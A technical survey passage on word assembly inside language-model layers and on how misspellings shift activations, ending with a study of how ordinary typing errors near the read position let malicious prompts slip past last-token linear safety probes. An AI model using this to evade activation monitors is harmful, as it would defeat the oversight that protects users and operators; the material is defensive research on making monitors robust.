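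The late layers are harder to reconcile with the four-stage account. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found heads there that attend to the current or previous token, especially in models with rotary position encoding. Local attention therefore returns at the end of the network. In the four-stage account, the model has already joined the word fragments by then, so attention to the previous token is not enough to show that a head is assembling words.

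### From meaning to the next token

For the second stage, Lad and colleagues trained probes to detect whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. "Bank", for example, has different meanings in "the river bank" and "the robbed bank". In all the model families, accuracy rose through the early layers, peaked in the middle and then declined. It stayed below about 65%, compared with 50% for guessing, so the results show where this information is easiest to read, but they don't show that it is easy to read in any layer.

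Meanwhile, the logit lens showed little sign of a prediction. Lad and colleagues measured the entropy of its output, which is zero bits when one token has all the probability and about 15.6 bits when 50,000 tokens are equally likely. Both the entropy and the divergence from the final prediction stayed high through the early and middle layers and began to fall steadily around the midpoint. The middle layers therefore contain meaning that the model has not yet turned into an output.

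The third and fourth stages rest largely on two kinds of neuron. When a feed-forward neuron fires, it adds its own output vector $w_{\mathrm{out}}$ to the residual stream. Multiplying that vector by the unembedding matrix gives the neuron's direct effect on the score of every token in the vocabulary:

$$\text{effect on scores} = W_U\, w_{\mathrm{out}}$$

For most neurons, these effects are small and evenly spread. A *prediction neuron* strongly raises the scores of a few tokens, perhaps those ending in "ing", and a *suppression neuron* strongly lowers the scores of a few. In all 16 models, prediction neurons started to appear around the middle layers and became more common until the last few layers, where suppression neurons outnumbered them. The classification uses only the weights, so it shows what a neuron would do when it fires, but not how often it fires. It also misses any effect that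 passes through later layers, which is probably most of what an early neuron does.

Lad and colleagues tested the sharpening stage by running each layer in a block of five twice, for example in the order 5-5-6-6-7-7-8-8-9-9. Repeats in the second half of the network lowered the entropy of the final prediction, and repeats at 80% to 90% of the depth also improved benchmark scores. The better scores suggest that the extra passes removed wrong candidates, whereas lower entropy alone would only show that the model had become more confident.

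The boundary between meaning and prediction is less clear with a better lens. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) applied the tuned lens to four models, including Llama 2-7B and Llama 3-8B. In Pythia-6.9B, the top prediction after the first layer was one of the ten most common tokens more than 75% of the time, compared with about a third of the time after the last layer. Roughly 80% of those early predictions changed before the last layer. They conclude that the early predictions are guesses that later layers refine. But a lens trained to match the final output will favour common tokens wherever an activation holds little information, so the lens may produce some of these guesses itself. The researchers tested the lens and maintain that the guesses reflect what the early layers contain.

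### Larger models and other ways to divide the depth

Csordás and colleagues studied the same question in Llama 3.1 70B, which is ten times the size of the largest model in the original study. Using mostly ten maths problems, they skipped a layer at earlier positions in a text and measured what changed at later positions. Skipping a layer in the first half of the model had large effects, while skipping one in the second half had almost none, apart from a few layers at the very top. The second-half layers were still just as important for the prediction at their own position. The first half thus gathers information that later tokens will use, and the second half mainly adjusts the current output. This supports the idea that layers change function near the midpoint, where Lad and colleagues place the start of prediction.

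They also trained linear maps from every layer of Qwen 2.5 1.5B to every layer of the 14B version. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, as if the same process were stretched over more layers in the deeper model. Word assembly doesn't seem to stretch this way, because it takes the same number of layers in Pythia models with 16, 24 and 32 layers. The maps may be too coarse to show an exception that lasts only a few layers.

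Csordás and colleagues found no trend towards using deeper layers for harder maths problems or for questions that needed more reasoning steps. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) reports the same underuse of later layers in Qwen 2.5 models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, including versions trained to reason at length. Gupta and colleagues did find that common function words reached the top of the tuned lens's list earlier than nouns and verbs, and that the first token of a multi-token answer took more layers than the rest. These results don't conflict, because Csordás and colleagues measured which layers affect later computation, while Gupta and colleagues measured when the eventual answer first becomes readable.

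The most developed alternative, from Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues, has three phases: mixing in roughly the first 20% of the layers, compression up to about 85%, and refinement after that. They tested models from 410 million to 120 billion parameters. They propose that the enormous vector at the start marker causes the phase boundaries, with its appearance starting compression and its relative shrinkage ending it. When they removed the first feed-forward layer's contribution at that position in Llama 3-8B, the attention sinks and the compression both disappeared, and entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02.

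This entropy measures how evenly all the vectors in a text spread over different directions, and one huge vector is enough to lower it. Suppose a text has 100 positions, with a vector of length 1,000 at the marker and vectors of length 1 everywhere else. The share of the total squared length that lies along a single direction is then at least

$$\frac{1000^2}{1000^2 + 99} \approx 99.99\%$$

whatever the other 99 vectors contain. "Compression" in this sense doesn't mean that the vector for a word has lost information. For a probe that reads a word's own position, the four-stage account is more relevant, even though the three-phase account has the better-tested mechanism.

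The phases also depend on a model's design. *Attention Projection Mixing with Exogenous Anchors* (2026) found no clear compression phase in models with gated attention, which can turn down a head's output without needing a sink. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) studied models that run the same block of layers several times. Ouro learned a sequence of attention patterns much like Llama's and repeated it in every loop. Huginn did not resemble any ordinary model, probably because rescaling the residual stream at every layer prevents the enormous vectors from forming. Parcae models matched a non-looped version of themselves, but both differed from older language models.

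In Ouro's later loops, the first layers also turn the vector from a next-token prediction back into a form that the layers can process further. Blayney and colleagues call this repeated "detokenization", but it differs from joining the fragments of a word, and their experiments did not examine split words. Because a late layer in one loop can come just before an early layer in the next, a probe on a late layer is not necessarily reading near the model's output.

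Lad and colleagues caution that the boundaries between their stages are approximate, that several stages may take place within one layer, and that their curves are averages from which individual tokens may depart. They also did not isolate the reasons models differ. Based on its own interventions, *Depth-Wise Inference Dynamics in Transformers* (2026) similarly describes exploration, selection and refinement as coarse summaries of components that change less in unison than layer averages suggest.

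The later work supports a broad order of processing more than it supports four separate stages. The change near the midpoint has the firmest support, because interventions, lenses and neuron counts all point to it. Whole-layer experiments show no comparable marker for the end of detokenization, which occurs at different depths depending on the word and the model.

### What this predicts for probes

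The hypothesis predicts that a probe will read spelling and token identity best in the early layers, meaning in the middle layers, and the model's upcoming output in the late layers. Gupta and colleagues illustrate the late-layer prediction with an experiment in which they took an activation from a task with the answers "positive" and "negative" and inserted it into a multiple-choice question. Pythia-6.9B still answered with one of the letters A to D when they swapped the activation in an early layer, but it answered "positive" or "negative" when they did so in a late layer.

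If someone misspells a word in a harmful request, an early-layer probe receives different fragments, so its score should change. A middle-layer probe should give nearly the same score for both spellings if the model has assembled the intended word. A late-layer probe's score should depend on the model's reply. It should hardly change if the model would refuse both versions, but it could change a lot if the typo leads the model to comply, even though the request means the same thing.

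The prediction is about which information is easiest to read, not which information is present. Later layers can overwrite what the residual stream contains, and they seem to do this with fragments, but some spelling information may survive to the end. "Early" has to mean the layers before the word is complete, and the share of the network they make up varies between models.

Testing this hypothesis requires applying the same probe at several depths to pairs of texts that differ in spelling but not in meaning. If scores for words that the model had clearly reassembled differed as much between spellings in the middle layers as in the early ones, that would be evidence against the hypothesis.

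## Misspellings, unusual splits and failed assembly

A word and its misspelling can produce similar activations only if the model recovers the intended word from both sets of fragments. Three things can make this hard. In an unusual split, an experimenter divides a correctly spelled word in different places than the tokenizer would, so the model only has to join the fragments. In a misspelling, the joined fragments don't form a word, so the model also has to work out which word the writer meant. In a failed assembly, the spelling and the split may both be normal, but no whole-word representation forms at the last token, or researchers can't detect one.

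### Unusual splits

When "advanced" is split into "advance" and "d", Llama 2-7B treats the "d" as the start of a new word, but it handles "ad" and "vanced" well. Busigin and Pinter measured a KL divergence of only 0.05 between its next-token predictions for that split and those for the intact word. The table gives the most likely next token for four more words with unusually large differences between their best and worst splits.

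| Word | Intact | Best split | Prediction | KL | Worst split | Prediction | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| shown | in | sh + own | in | 0.06 | show + n | ights | 4.51 |
| median | household | med + ian | et | 0.31 | media + n | ation | 5.85 |
| gender | , (comma) | g + ender | , (comma) | 0.05 | ge + nder | 8 | 3.85 |
| cried | out | c + ried | out | 0.27 | cr + ied | ie | 4.26 |

In all five words, the better split has the longer last fragment. A likely reason is that long fragments fit fewer words. Hardly any word except "advanced" ends in "vanced", while "d" could end or begin thousands of words. But length can't be the whole explanation, because "nder" has four letters and still fails, and "or" works after "po" but not after "err".

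These words show how much damage an unusual split can do. *Broken Tokens?* measured the typical effect by testing three chat models on 20 benchmarks, with the questions split randomly into finer tokens than the canonical ones. The table shows accuracy with canonical and random splits on school science (ARC-Easy), exam questions in many subjects (MMLU), trivia (TriviaQA) and maths word problems (GSM8K). The last row shows the share of its canonical accuracy that each model kept with random splits, averaged across all 20 benchmarks.

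| Benchmark | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 94.4% → 92.2% | 91.3% → 78.7% | 85.4% → 48.4% |
| MMLU | 71.7% → 68.0% | 68.2% → 56.6% | 59.5% → 43.2% |
| TriviaQA | 70.0% → 69.0% | 76.6% → 66.8% | 70.0% → 47.8% |
| GSM8K | 87.3% → 81.2% | 82.0% → 70.3% | 73.9% → 50.8% |
| **Average share kept** | 93.4% | 87.7% | 73.1% |

The shares in the last row are somewhat flattering, because a model that understood nothing would still get some multiple-choice questions right. OLMo-2-7B kept 57% of its accuracy on ARC-Easy, but guessing among four options already gives 25%. Of the accuracy above guessing, it kept only 39%:

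$$\frac{48.4 - 25}{85.4 - 25} \approx 0.39$$

The models also did worse as the fragments got smaller. With single characters, the average shares fell to 90.8%, 79.4% and 62.0%. But small fragments can help with tasks about letters. Llama-3.1-8B counted letters in words with 73.5% accuracy when it received the text as characters, compared with 66.5% with its normal tokenization.

### Recovering a word but copying its form

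A model may recover the words in a prompt and still answer badly. *Broken Tokens?* also tested base models, which have learned to continue text but not yet to answer requests. Given prompts split into single characters, the base versions of OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1 wrote near-gibberish, in which at most 32% of the words were among the 10,000 most common in English. Yet the gibberish was sometimes relevant to the prompt. When a user who liked to host guests asked for a recipe, one base model wrote about "haviin gauests at your hoome".

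Two tests on Llama-3.1-8B suggest an explanation. In the first, researchers asked the model to repeat an unusually split word while correcting any typos. The base version succeeded 90.8% of the time and the chat version 92.0%. In the second, they gave the model a misspelt word and a correctly spelt word with an unusual split, and the model had to pick the misspelt one. The base version chose correctly 48.2% of the time and the chat version 55.8%, compared with 50% for guessing.

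Both the base and chat versions apparently recover the word but treat its odd split as a misspelling. The base model then continues in the same style. This makes sense for a model trained to predict text, since a page with many misspellings probably contains more of them. The chat model has learned to answer in clean prose however the request is written. In another experiment, a small Llama model learned to answer in clean prose only if special markers separated the request from the answer during training. When it was trained with the markers, 79% of the words it wrote were on the common-word list, compared with 7% without them.

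A model could pass the repetition test by copying letters, so the test is weaker evidence of word assembly than experiments on activations. The misspelling test suggests that a model can recover a word and still retain information that its form was unusual, which those experiments could easily miss.

### Misspelt words

Kaplan and colleagues made typos in words that have their own token in Llama 2-7B's vocabulary. They swapped two neighbouring letters, deleted a letter or inserted one, which broke each word into two to five tokens. Their examples for "development" show how much one small change can alter the fragments:

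| Change | Spelling | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Swap | develpoment | de, vel, p, oment |
| Deletion | develoment | de, vel, oment |
| Insertion | develfopment | dev, elf, op, ment |

They then applied their version of the logit lens to the last fragment and checked whether the closest vocabulary entry was the correctly spelt word.

| Input | Success in the best layer | Success in at least one layer |
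|---|---|---|
| Correct spelling, unusual split | more than 80% | 93.2% |
| Misspelling | about 40% | 66% |

Success peaked at around layer 15 in both cases, so the model seems to process misspellings at similar layers but less reliably. Llama 3-8B and Mistral-7B recovered more of the misspelt words than Llama 2-7B.

The difference between the rows roughly measures the effect of wrong letters beyond that of an unusual split. The measure is rough because a typo can also produce more misleading fragments than a random cut would, such as the "elf" in "develfopment".

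A failure in this test doesn't prove that the model has lost the word. The activation might represent "development, but misspelt", which would lie further from the vocabulary entry, or a partly finished word that later layers could complete. A newer tool, *iLens* (Banayeeanzade, Hasani and colleagues, 2026), could help to test the second possibility. It runs the vector at one position through the remaining layers while blocking attention to all other positions, so the model can finish processing the vector without using the other fragments. In most of the 18 language models tested, this method had the best average success at finding the expected concept, and it often did so in earlier layers than the logit lens. If the same is true of misspelt words, the 40% figure underestimates how often the activation contains enough to identify the word.

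### Neurons that respond to typos

*Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2025) searched for the components that handle typos in ten models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. The models had to name a word from its definition, for example "cygnet" from "a young swan". For each model, the researchers kept only the definitions it answered correctly. They inserted a random letter or digit into the part of the definition that mattered most for the answer, for example turning "young" into "youneg".

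The tokenizer splits "youneg" into "you" and "neg", so a neuron that fires on it might be responding to the split and not to the typo. As a control, the researchers also gave the models the correct spelling in the same number of tokens, such as "y" and "oung". They scored each neuron *n* by how much more it fired on the typo than on either correctly spelt version:

$$\Delta_n = s_n^{\text{typo}} - \max\left(s_n^{\text{clean}},\, s_n^{\text{split}}\right)$$

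Here *s* is the neuron's average activation at the altered word and at the position where the model starts its answer. The 0.5% of neurons with the highest scores counted as "typo neurons".

If these neurons repair typos, setting their outputs to zero should lower accuracy on misspelt definitions but not on correctly spelt ones. The table shows accuracy for five of the ten models. With no outputs set to zero, accuracy on the correctly spelt definitions was 100% because of how the researchers chose them.

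| Model | Correct spelling: random neurons removed | Correct spelling: typo neurons removed | One typo: nothing removed | One typo: random neurons removed | One typo: typo neurons removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 98% | 84% | 86% | 87% | 73% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 98% | 96% | 95% | 94% | 91% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99% | 83% | 94% | 93% | 80% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 99% | 84% | 92% | 91% | 71% |
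| Qwen 2.5 32B | 99% | 93% | 96% | 96% | 85% |

Typo neurons matter more than random ones in every model, but their role isn't limited to typos. In all six Gemma and Llama models, removing them reduced performance on correctly spelled words by at least as many percentage points as on typos. The loss was larger on typos in only three of the four Qwen models, by four or five points. Tsuji and colleagues conclude that the neurons also help with general grammar and word structure. That would fit the idea that models repair typos with the same mechanisms they use to assemble ordinary words.

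The evidence for specialized attention heads is weaker. The heads whose attention changed most on typos spread it more widely over the text, which might help a model guess the intended word from context. But in the 9-billion and 27-billion-parameter Gemma models, removing these heads did less harm than removing the same number of random heads. In the Llama models and the two largest Qwen models, removing either set of heads ruined performance, so the comparison doesn't show whether the typo-sensitive heads matter more. The researchers ran each experiment once, and with only 10 or 22 heads removed from the larger Gemma models, the result could depend heavily on which random heads they drew.

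### Early and late repair

All ten models have many typo neurons in the middle layers. The Gemma 2 models also have many in the first fifth of the network and few in the last fifth, while the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models have many in the last fifth.

Tsuji and colleagues explain this by what the layers do at each stage of processing. Early layers join tokens into words, so Gemma could correct a typo as it assembles the word. Late layers turn the model's internal representation back into tokens and remove unlikely candidates, so Llama and Qwen could remove the effects of a typo there as noise. In the middle layers, the models would use the wider context to work out what the writer meant. The division isn't fixed, because the share of typo neurons in Gemma's late layers also rose when the researchers put 16 typos in each definition. They don't know what causes the division, but suggest differences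 in training methods or data.

The same contrast appeared when Yang and colleagues split words into single characters, with Gemma recovering most of them earlier than Llama.

A neuron that fires on typos may be repairing them or only reacting to them, and the scoring method can't tell which. Tsuji and colleagues compared definitions that Gemma 2 still answered correctly after a typo with ones that it got wrong. In the two larger of the three models, more of the early typo neurons were active when the answer was wrong. In all three, neurons between about 20% and 40% of the way through the network were more active when the answer was right. These results make it doubtful that the earliest typo neurons do the repair, and suggest that slightly later layers do.

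The late typo neurons in Llama and Qwen are also ambiguous. Because the score includes the position where the answer starts, some of them may respond to a less certain answer rather than to the misspelt word. Late repair of this kind could correct the model's output without correcting the activation at the misspelt word. It would not help a probe that reads that word in a middle layer, because the repair would happen in a later layer and at a different position.

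### Predicting failed assembly

The hardest failures to study involve words with normal spelling and a normal split. Llama 2-7B failed to repeat 22.6% of these words from a single activation, whichever layer it came from. The words have no one-token version to compare against, so it's hard to say what went wrong. Busigin and Pinter therefore trained a probe to predict failure, using words for which they could measure it.

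They ranked artificially split words by canonicity, the late-layer similarity between a split word and its one-token version. The top fifth counted as successes and the bottom fifth as failures, and they left out the middle three-fifths. They then took the activations at the last fragment after layer 2, averaged them within each group, and used the direction from one average to the other as the probe:

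$$\hat{d} = \frac{\mu_{\text{success}} - \mu_{\text{failure}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{success}} - \mu_{\text{failure}} \rVert}$$

A new word's score is how far its activation extends in this direction, $x \cdot \hat{d}$. Suppose activations had only two numbers, averaging (4, 1) for successes and (1, 5) for failures. The difference is (3, −4), which has length 5, so the direction is (0.6, −0.8). The average success scores 1.6 and the average failure −3.4. A new activation of (3, 2) scores 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 × 2 = 0.2, which is closer to the average success.

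The table gives the AUROC for two-token words. For each of the twelve models, the researchers read the layer at which patching closed 80% of the gap.

| Probe trained on | Tested on | Llama 2-7B | All twelve models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words alone | Other words alone | 0.94 | 0.76–0.94 |
| Words in Wikipedia sentences | Other words in sentences | 0.97 | 0.86–0.99 |
| Words alone | Other words in sentences | 0.91 | within 0.04 of the score for words alone |

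The AUROC fell to about 0.5, the chance level, when the labels were randomly shuffled, so the probe detects a real difference. It does so well before layer 30, where canonicity can be measured.

The last row shows that a probe trained on words alone also works in ordinary text in early layers. By layer 2, attention has moved little information from the surrounding sentence to the word's last position, so the activation there is similar to the one for the word alone. In deeper layers, that position also receives information about the context, and the direction learned from words alone no longer matches. The probe's AUROC later drops below 0.7 in Pythia-6.9B, GPT-2 XL and OPT-6.7B, but stays above 0.8 in GPT-J-6B and Gemma-2-2B. Probes trained on sentences keep working in the deeper layers, so the information is still there but in a different direction.

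Busigin and Pinter suggest using such a probe to flag failures before the model finishes its answer. The scores probably overstate how well this would work, because real text would include the middling words that Busigin and Pinter left out. The probe may also rely partly on the last fragment alone. An activation in layer 2 still contains much of that fragment's embedding, and a probe that only associated endings such as "d" and "n" with failure would classify many words correctly. The researchers kept different splits of the same word from appearing in both training and test data, but different words can share a last fragment. The last fragment can't fully explain the scores, because the AUROC rises over the first layers even though the fragment is available from the start. Testing the probe on last fragments that were absent from its training data would show how much it relies on them.

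The most important gap is that every word in these experiments has its own token. Nobody has shown that the probe works on rare words, technical terms and names that the tokenizer always splits, which are the words most likely to cause trouble. Researchers could test this by checking whether the probe's scores predict which of these words Patchscopes can decode.

### Training on varied splits

Models are normally trained on only one split of each word, so one remedy is to train them on several. Steger, Li and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* using StochasTok, an existing method that repeatedly replaces a random token with two smaller tokens that spell the same string.

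StochasTok favours some splits over others and can't produce every split. In one example, the vocabulary contains "re", "vol" and "ution" but neither "revol" nor "volution". StochasTok can't split "revolution" into "re", "vol" and "ution", because it divides a token in two at each step and the first step would have to produce "revol" or "volution". Steger and colleagues therefore also designed Uniform-K, which chooses with equal probability among all tokenizations of a text that have a given number of extra splits.

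They fine-tuned a Llama model with about one billion parameters on questions about the letters in words, and then tested it with random splits.

| Splits used in fine-tuning | Accuracy, canonical split | Change with random splits |
|---|---|---|
| Canonical only | 94.0% | −29.8 points |
| StochasTok, 1 extra split per 10 tokens | 94.8% | −11.7 |
| StochasTok, 1 extra split per 2 tokens | 94.8% | −0.5 |
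| Uniform-K, 1 extra split per 10 tokens | 93.8% | −4.8 |
| Uniform-K, 1 extra split per 2 tokens | 96.2% | −0.6 |

One extra split for every two tokens was enough to remove almost all of the loss, without lowering accuracy on normal text or slowing inference. Varied splits during initial training helped less. In a 50-million-parameter model, they gave only mild protection unless fine-tuning also used varied splits.

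Showing a model unusual splits in its prompt, without training, also had limited effects. When the prompt contained ten solved examples in random splits instead of canonical ones, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model improved from 70.3% to 81.7% on randomly split questions about letters, but only from 71.3% to 75.2% on ARC-Easy.

Varied splits clearly make answers more robust, but it's less clear that they improve word assembly. The fine-tuning task was about letters, which smaller fragments make easier to identify, so the model might have learned to use the fragments directly. The training text was also spelled correctly, so these experiments don't show whether the benefit extends to typos.

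### How complete the repair is

The typos in the experiments on activations were artificial. In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) generated more realistic typos for twelve languages. For example, their program replaces a letter with one from a neighbouring key, and swaps two letters only if a touch typist would type them with different hands. They tested 18 open models from the Gemma, Qwen and OLMo families.

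Models handled these typos better than random ones, possibly because similar mistakes appeared in their training text. They might learn a common misspelling much as they learn the fragments of a correctly spelt word. If so, tests with strings such as "youneg" underestimate how well models repair everyday typos.

Realistic typos still lowered scores, by amounts that depended on the task. When 10% of words had typos, the Qwen models' average reading comprehension score fell from over 50 to around 45, but they were almost as good as before at judging whether one sentence follows from another. Their average maths score fell from about 40 to 27 when 70% of words had typos. Zhao and colleagues suggest that typos disrupt multi-step reasoning more than classification. When steps build on one another, a single unrecovered word would have more chances to cause a wrong answer.

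Repair is therefore a matter of degree. A model often recovers enough of a misspelt word's meaning to do the task, but the activation can still differ from that of the correct spelling. The size of the difference depends on the model, the word and the layer.

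## How typing errors change what a probe reads

A misspelling affects an activation monitor only if the resulting change in the activation also changes the monitor's score. David, Fomin and LeVi, of the security company Zenity, tested this with ordinary typing errors in *Latent Undertow* (2026). They found that about three errors per message made a probe that reads a single token position miss many more malicious prompts, although the models usually still understood the request.

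Errors like these are common. The paper cites a figure of over 40% of user inputs, which comes from *Resilience of Large Language Models for Noisy Instructions* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2024). That study used GPT-4 to check 500 real chatbot inputs for typos, grammar mistakes and unrelated content, so the share with typing errors alone is probably lower.

### How a linear monitor scores an activation

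The simplest monitor is a linear probe at one read position, often the last token of the user's message. Its score for an activation *x* is the usual weighted sum:

$$s = w \cdot x + b$$

Here *w* holds the learned weights and *b* is the constant. The monitor flags the message if *s* is above its threshold. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes monitors of this general type for requests that could help with cyberattacks. Google used the paper's findings when it deployed probes in Gemini. A probe takes very little compute to run because it reuses activations the model already computes.

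If a typo changes the activation from *x* to *x′*, the score changes by $w \cdot (x' - x)$. David and colleagues found that typos turn the activation but leave its length *R* about the same. For a turn of angle θ, the distance between the old and new vectors is the chord of a circle, which limits how far the score can move:

$$\lVert x' - x \rVert = 2R\sin(\theta/2), \qquad |\Delta s| \le \lVert w \rVert \cdot 2R\sin(\theta/2)$$

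If an activation of length 10 turns by 50°, the chord is 20 × sin 25° ≈ 8.5. If *w* has length 1, the score can change by at most about 8.5.

How much the score changes depends on the direction in which the activation turns. Suppose an activation of length 10 starts at 20° from *w* and *b* is zero, so the score is 10 × cos 20° ≈ 9.4. Turning 50° further away from *w* lowers the score to 10 × cos 70° ≈ 3.4, below a threshold of 5. That turn moves the activation a distance of about 8.5. But most directions in Llama's 4,096-dimensional space are almost perpendicular to *w*, so a shift of the same size in a random direction would typically change the score by only about 0.13. A large rotation is therefore a reason to test a probe, but it doesn't prove that the probe will fail.

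### A large turn that fades within ten tokens

David and colleagues measured the rotation in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. They took 100 ordinary prompts of 100 to 300 words, replaced a letter with one from a neighbouring key at up to four positions, and compared the activations at the altered token before and after the change. They used only typos that didn't change the number of tokens in the word.

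The average rotation was between 43° and 56°, depending on the model and layer. Rotation varied a lot from typo to typo, with standard deviations of 10° to 24°. It showed no consistent trend across the four depths tested in each model. In Llama these were layers 8, 16, 24 and 31, so the result doesn't cover the first layers, where most word assembly takes place.

The effect on later tokens is much smaller. A typo affects them only through attention, which mixes its effect with information from the rest of the text. In Llama, the rotation fell below 15% of its original size within about ten tokens at all four depths. The other two models showed a similar decline, although Qwen's was somewhat uneven in the middle layers.

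The effect of a typing error therefore depends strongly on its distance from the read position. The table shows how many degrees single errors rotated the activation at the end of the message in layer 31 of Llama. For comparison, the activations of two different prompts were 34.6° apart on average at that position.

| Error | Distance from the read position | Turn at the read position |
|---|---|---|
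| Neighbouring key | 10 tokens | 4.7° |
| Missing space | 10 tokens | 3.4° |
| Full stop for a question mark | 1 token | 7.9° |

The paper's discussion places the 43° to 56° rotation at the end of the message, but the experiments measured it at the typo itself. As the table shows, a single error in the middle of a message has only a small effect on a probe that reads the end.

The effects of multiple typos add up. Two typos about two tokens apart shifted later activations about 1.6 times as much as the first typo alone. When the typos were further apart, the shift matched that of a single typo until the second one occurred, then settled at 1.8 to 2 times the single-typo shift.

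### Why detection falls while AUROC barely moves

To test how typing errors affect a monitor, David and colleagues trained a linear probe to separate malicious prompts from harmless ones. The probe read activations at the end of the user's message from layer 31, the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The data came from 29 public datasets with about 168,000 examples, a third of them malicious. They trained the probe on clean text and then tested it on other examples from the same datasets, with and without errors.

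The errors were typos in the last word and in an earlier one, a misplaced capital, and wrong or missing punctuation at the end. Not every message had room for all of them, and an average of 3.3 characters changed per message. The researchers don't claim that this mixture matches what users type, so it is best understood as a stress test that uses ordinary mistakes.

| Text | AUROC | Detection at 1% false alarms | Detection at 5% false alarms |
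|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.998 | 97.4% | 99.5% |
| With typing errors | 0.993 | 85.4% | 96.7% |

At the stricter setting, the share of malicious prompts that the probe missed rose from 2.6% to 14.6%. AUROC fell by only 0.0055.

Both results can be true because AUROC compares every malicious prompt with every harmless one. Suppose that errors make 12% of the malicious prompts fall behind an extra 4.6% of the harmless ones. Each of these malicious prompts still scores higher than the vast majority of harmless ones, so the average barely changes:

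$$0.12 \times 0.046 \approx 0.0055$$

But a monitor that allows 1% false alarms flags only prompts that score higher than 99% of the harmless ones, so it would now miss all of that 12%. The real losses must be less uniform, but the small drop at 5% false alarms fits this explanation, because most of the affected prompts would still score above the lower threshold.

The score changes were concentrated in a minority of prompts. The median score hardly moved for either group, but one in twenty malicious prompts lost at least 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1, and one in twenty harmless prompts gained at least 0.185.

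A monitor can have a high AUROC but poor detection for reasons other than typos. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) tested a monitor for high-stakes messages that combined activations with visible information. Its AUROC was 0.957, but it caught only 64% of high-stakes messages at a threshold chosen in advance for a 5% false-alarm rate.

The threshold is another source of error. David and colleagues set it separately for clean and misspelt text, so that 1% of harmless messages raised an alarm in each. The 12-point loss therefore remains even after recalibration. A working monitor would normally apply one threshold to all messages. Because typing errors raised the scores of some harmless messages, such a monitor would probably catch more than 85.4% of misspelt malicious prompts but also flag more than 1% of misspelt harmless ones.

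In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) kept the probe, threshold and prompts the same and replaced the language model with an updated version. In the worst case, the false alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while AUROC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of their main tests. Choosing a new threshold from the scores of stored harmless prompts brought the false alarm rate back to the target. Such recalibration can correct a shift that moves most scores together, but it can't fully correct the effect of typos, because they make the scores of malicious and harmless prompts overlap more.

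### Probes that read more than one position

A probe can also combine information from many tokens, so a typo near one of them matters less. The table shows three ways to do this, with formulas simplified from Kramár and colleagues.

| Type | Score | What determines the result |
|---|---|---|
| Average | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_j w \cdot x_j$ | All tokens equally |
| Attention | $\sum_j a_j\,(v \cdot y_j)$ | Mostly the tokens with high learned weights $a_j$ |
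| Maximum | $\max_j\,(v \cdot y_j)$ | The highest-scoring token |

Here $x_j$ is the activation at token *j*, and $y_j$ is the same activation after a small neural network has transformed it. The probe calculates the attention weights from the activations, and the weights sum to one. Attention and maximum probes usually have several heads and add their results. Kramár and colleagues developed their maximum probe, MultiMax, for long prompts, where averaging could obscure a few harmful tokens.

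Suppose the four tokens of a short message score 1, 9, 2 and 4, and a typo lowers the last score to 0. The output of a probe that reads only the last token drops from 4 to 0. A probe that averages the scores outputs 3 instead of 4, and one that takes the maximum still outputs 9.

David and colleagues compared five probes on the errors near the end of the message and on a much harsher test, in which every other word had a typo. They then repeated both tests on datasets they had left out of training. The table shows the change in detection rate, in percentage points, at a 1% false alarm rate.

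| Probe | Familiar datasets, errors near the end | Familiar datasets, errors throughout | New datasets, errors near the end | New datasets, errors throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, last token | −12.0 | −6.9 | −3.5 | −5.3 |
| Linear, average of last 16 tokens | −0.9 | −4.5 | −0.9 | −4.1 |
| Neural network, average of all tokens | −0.3 | −16.8 | −1.5 | −5.1 |
| Attention, all tokens | −0.5 | −3.8 | +1.4 | −2.5 |
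| Maximum, all tokens | −0.5 | −3.9 | −1.0 | −6.2 |

On familiar datasets, any method of combining activations from several tokens removed nearly all of the loss from typing errors near the end of the input. A more complex classifier didn't help by itself. A small neural network that read only the last token, as the linear probe did, still lost 12.5 points, so the weakness comes from the read position, not the probe's simplicity.

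The last-token probe lost less performance when half the words had typos than when a few errors fell close to its read position. This fits the rapid decay, which means the position of errors can matter more than their number. For most of the other probes, errors throughout the message were much worse than a few errors, because few clean tokens remained.

The neural network that averages all tokens did worst on those errors. David and colleagues attribute this to uniform averaging, which can't give corrupted tokens less weight, whereas attention and maximum probes can. That can't be the whole explanation, because the probe that averages the last 16 tokens also weights them uniformly and lost only 4.5 points. The two probes differ in how many tokens they read and in whether they transform each activation before averaging, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of these differences.

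Typing errors cause smaller average losses on new datasets because the probes miss more malicious prompts there to begin with. Before the researchers added any errors, the five probes detected only 39% to 46% of malicious prompts at a 1% false alarm rate. The averages cover seven datasets, and on two of them the last-token probe caught less than 3% of malicious prompts even in clean text. Where it worked well on clean text, typos reduced detection about as much as on familiar datasets, from 82.4% to 71.2% on one new dataset and from 93.5% to 85.4% on another. Typing errors are a real problem for this probe, but moving to unfamiliar datasets reduces its detection far more.

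Independent work gives some support for reading several tokens. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained over 2,000 probes to predict whether a model's answer was reliable. On unfamiliar data, probes that combined information from all the answer's tokens worked better than those that read only one. But even the better designs deteriorated quickly as the data became less like the training set, and these probes had a different task, so the result supports the general principle more than any particular design.

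### Training on typos and reading after a fixed text

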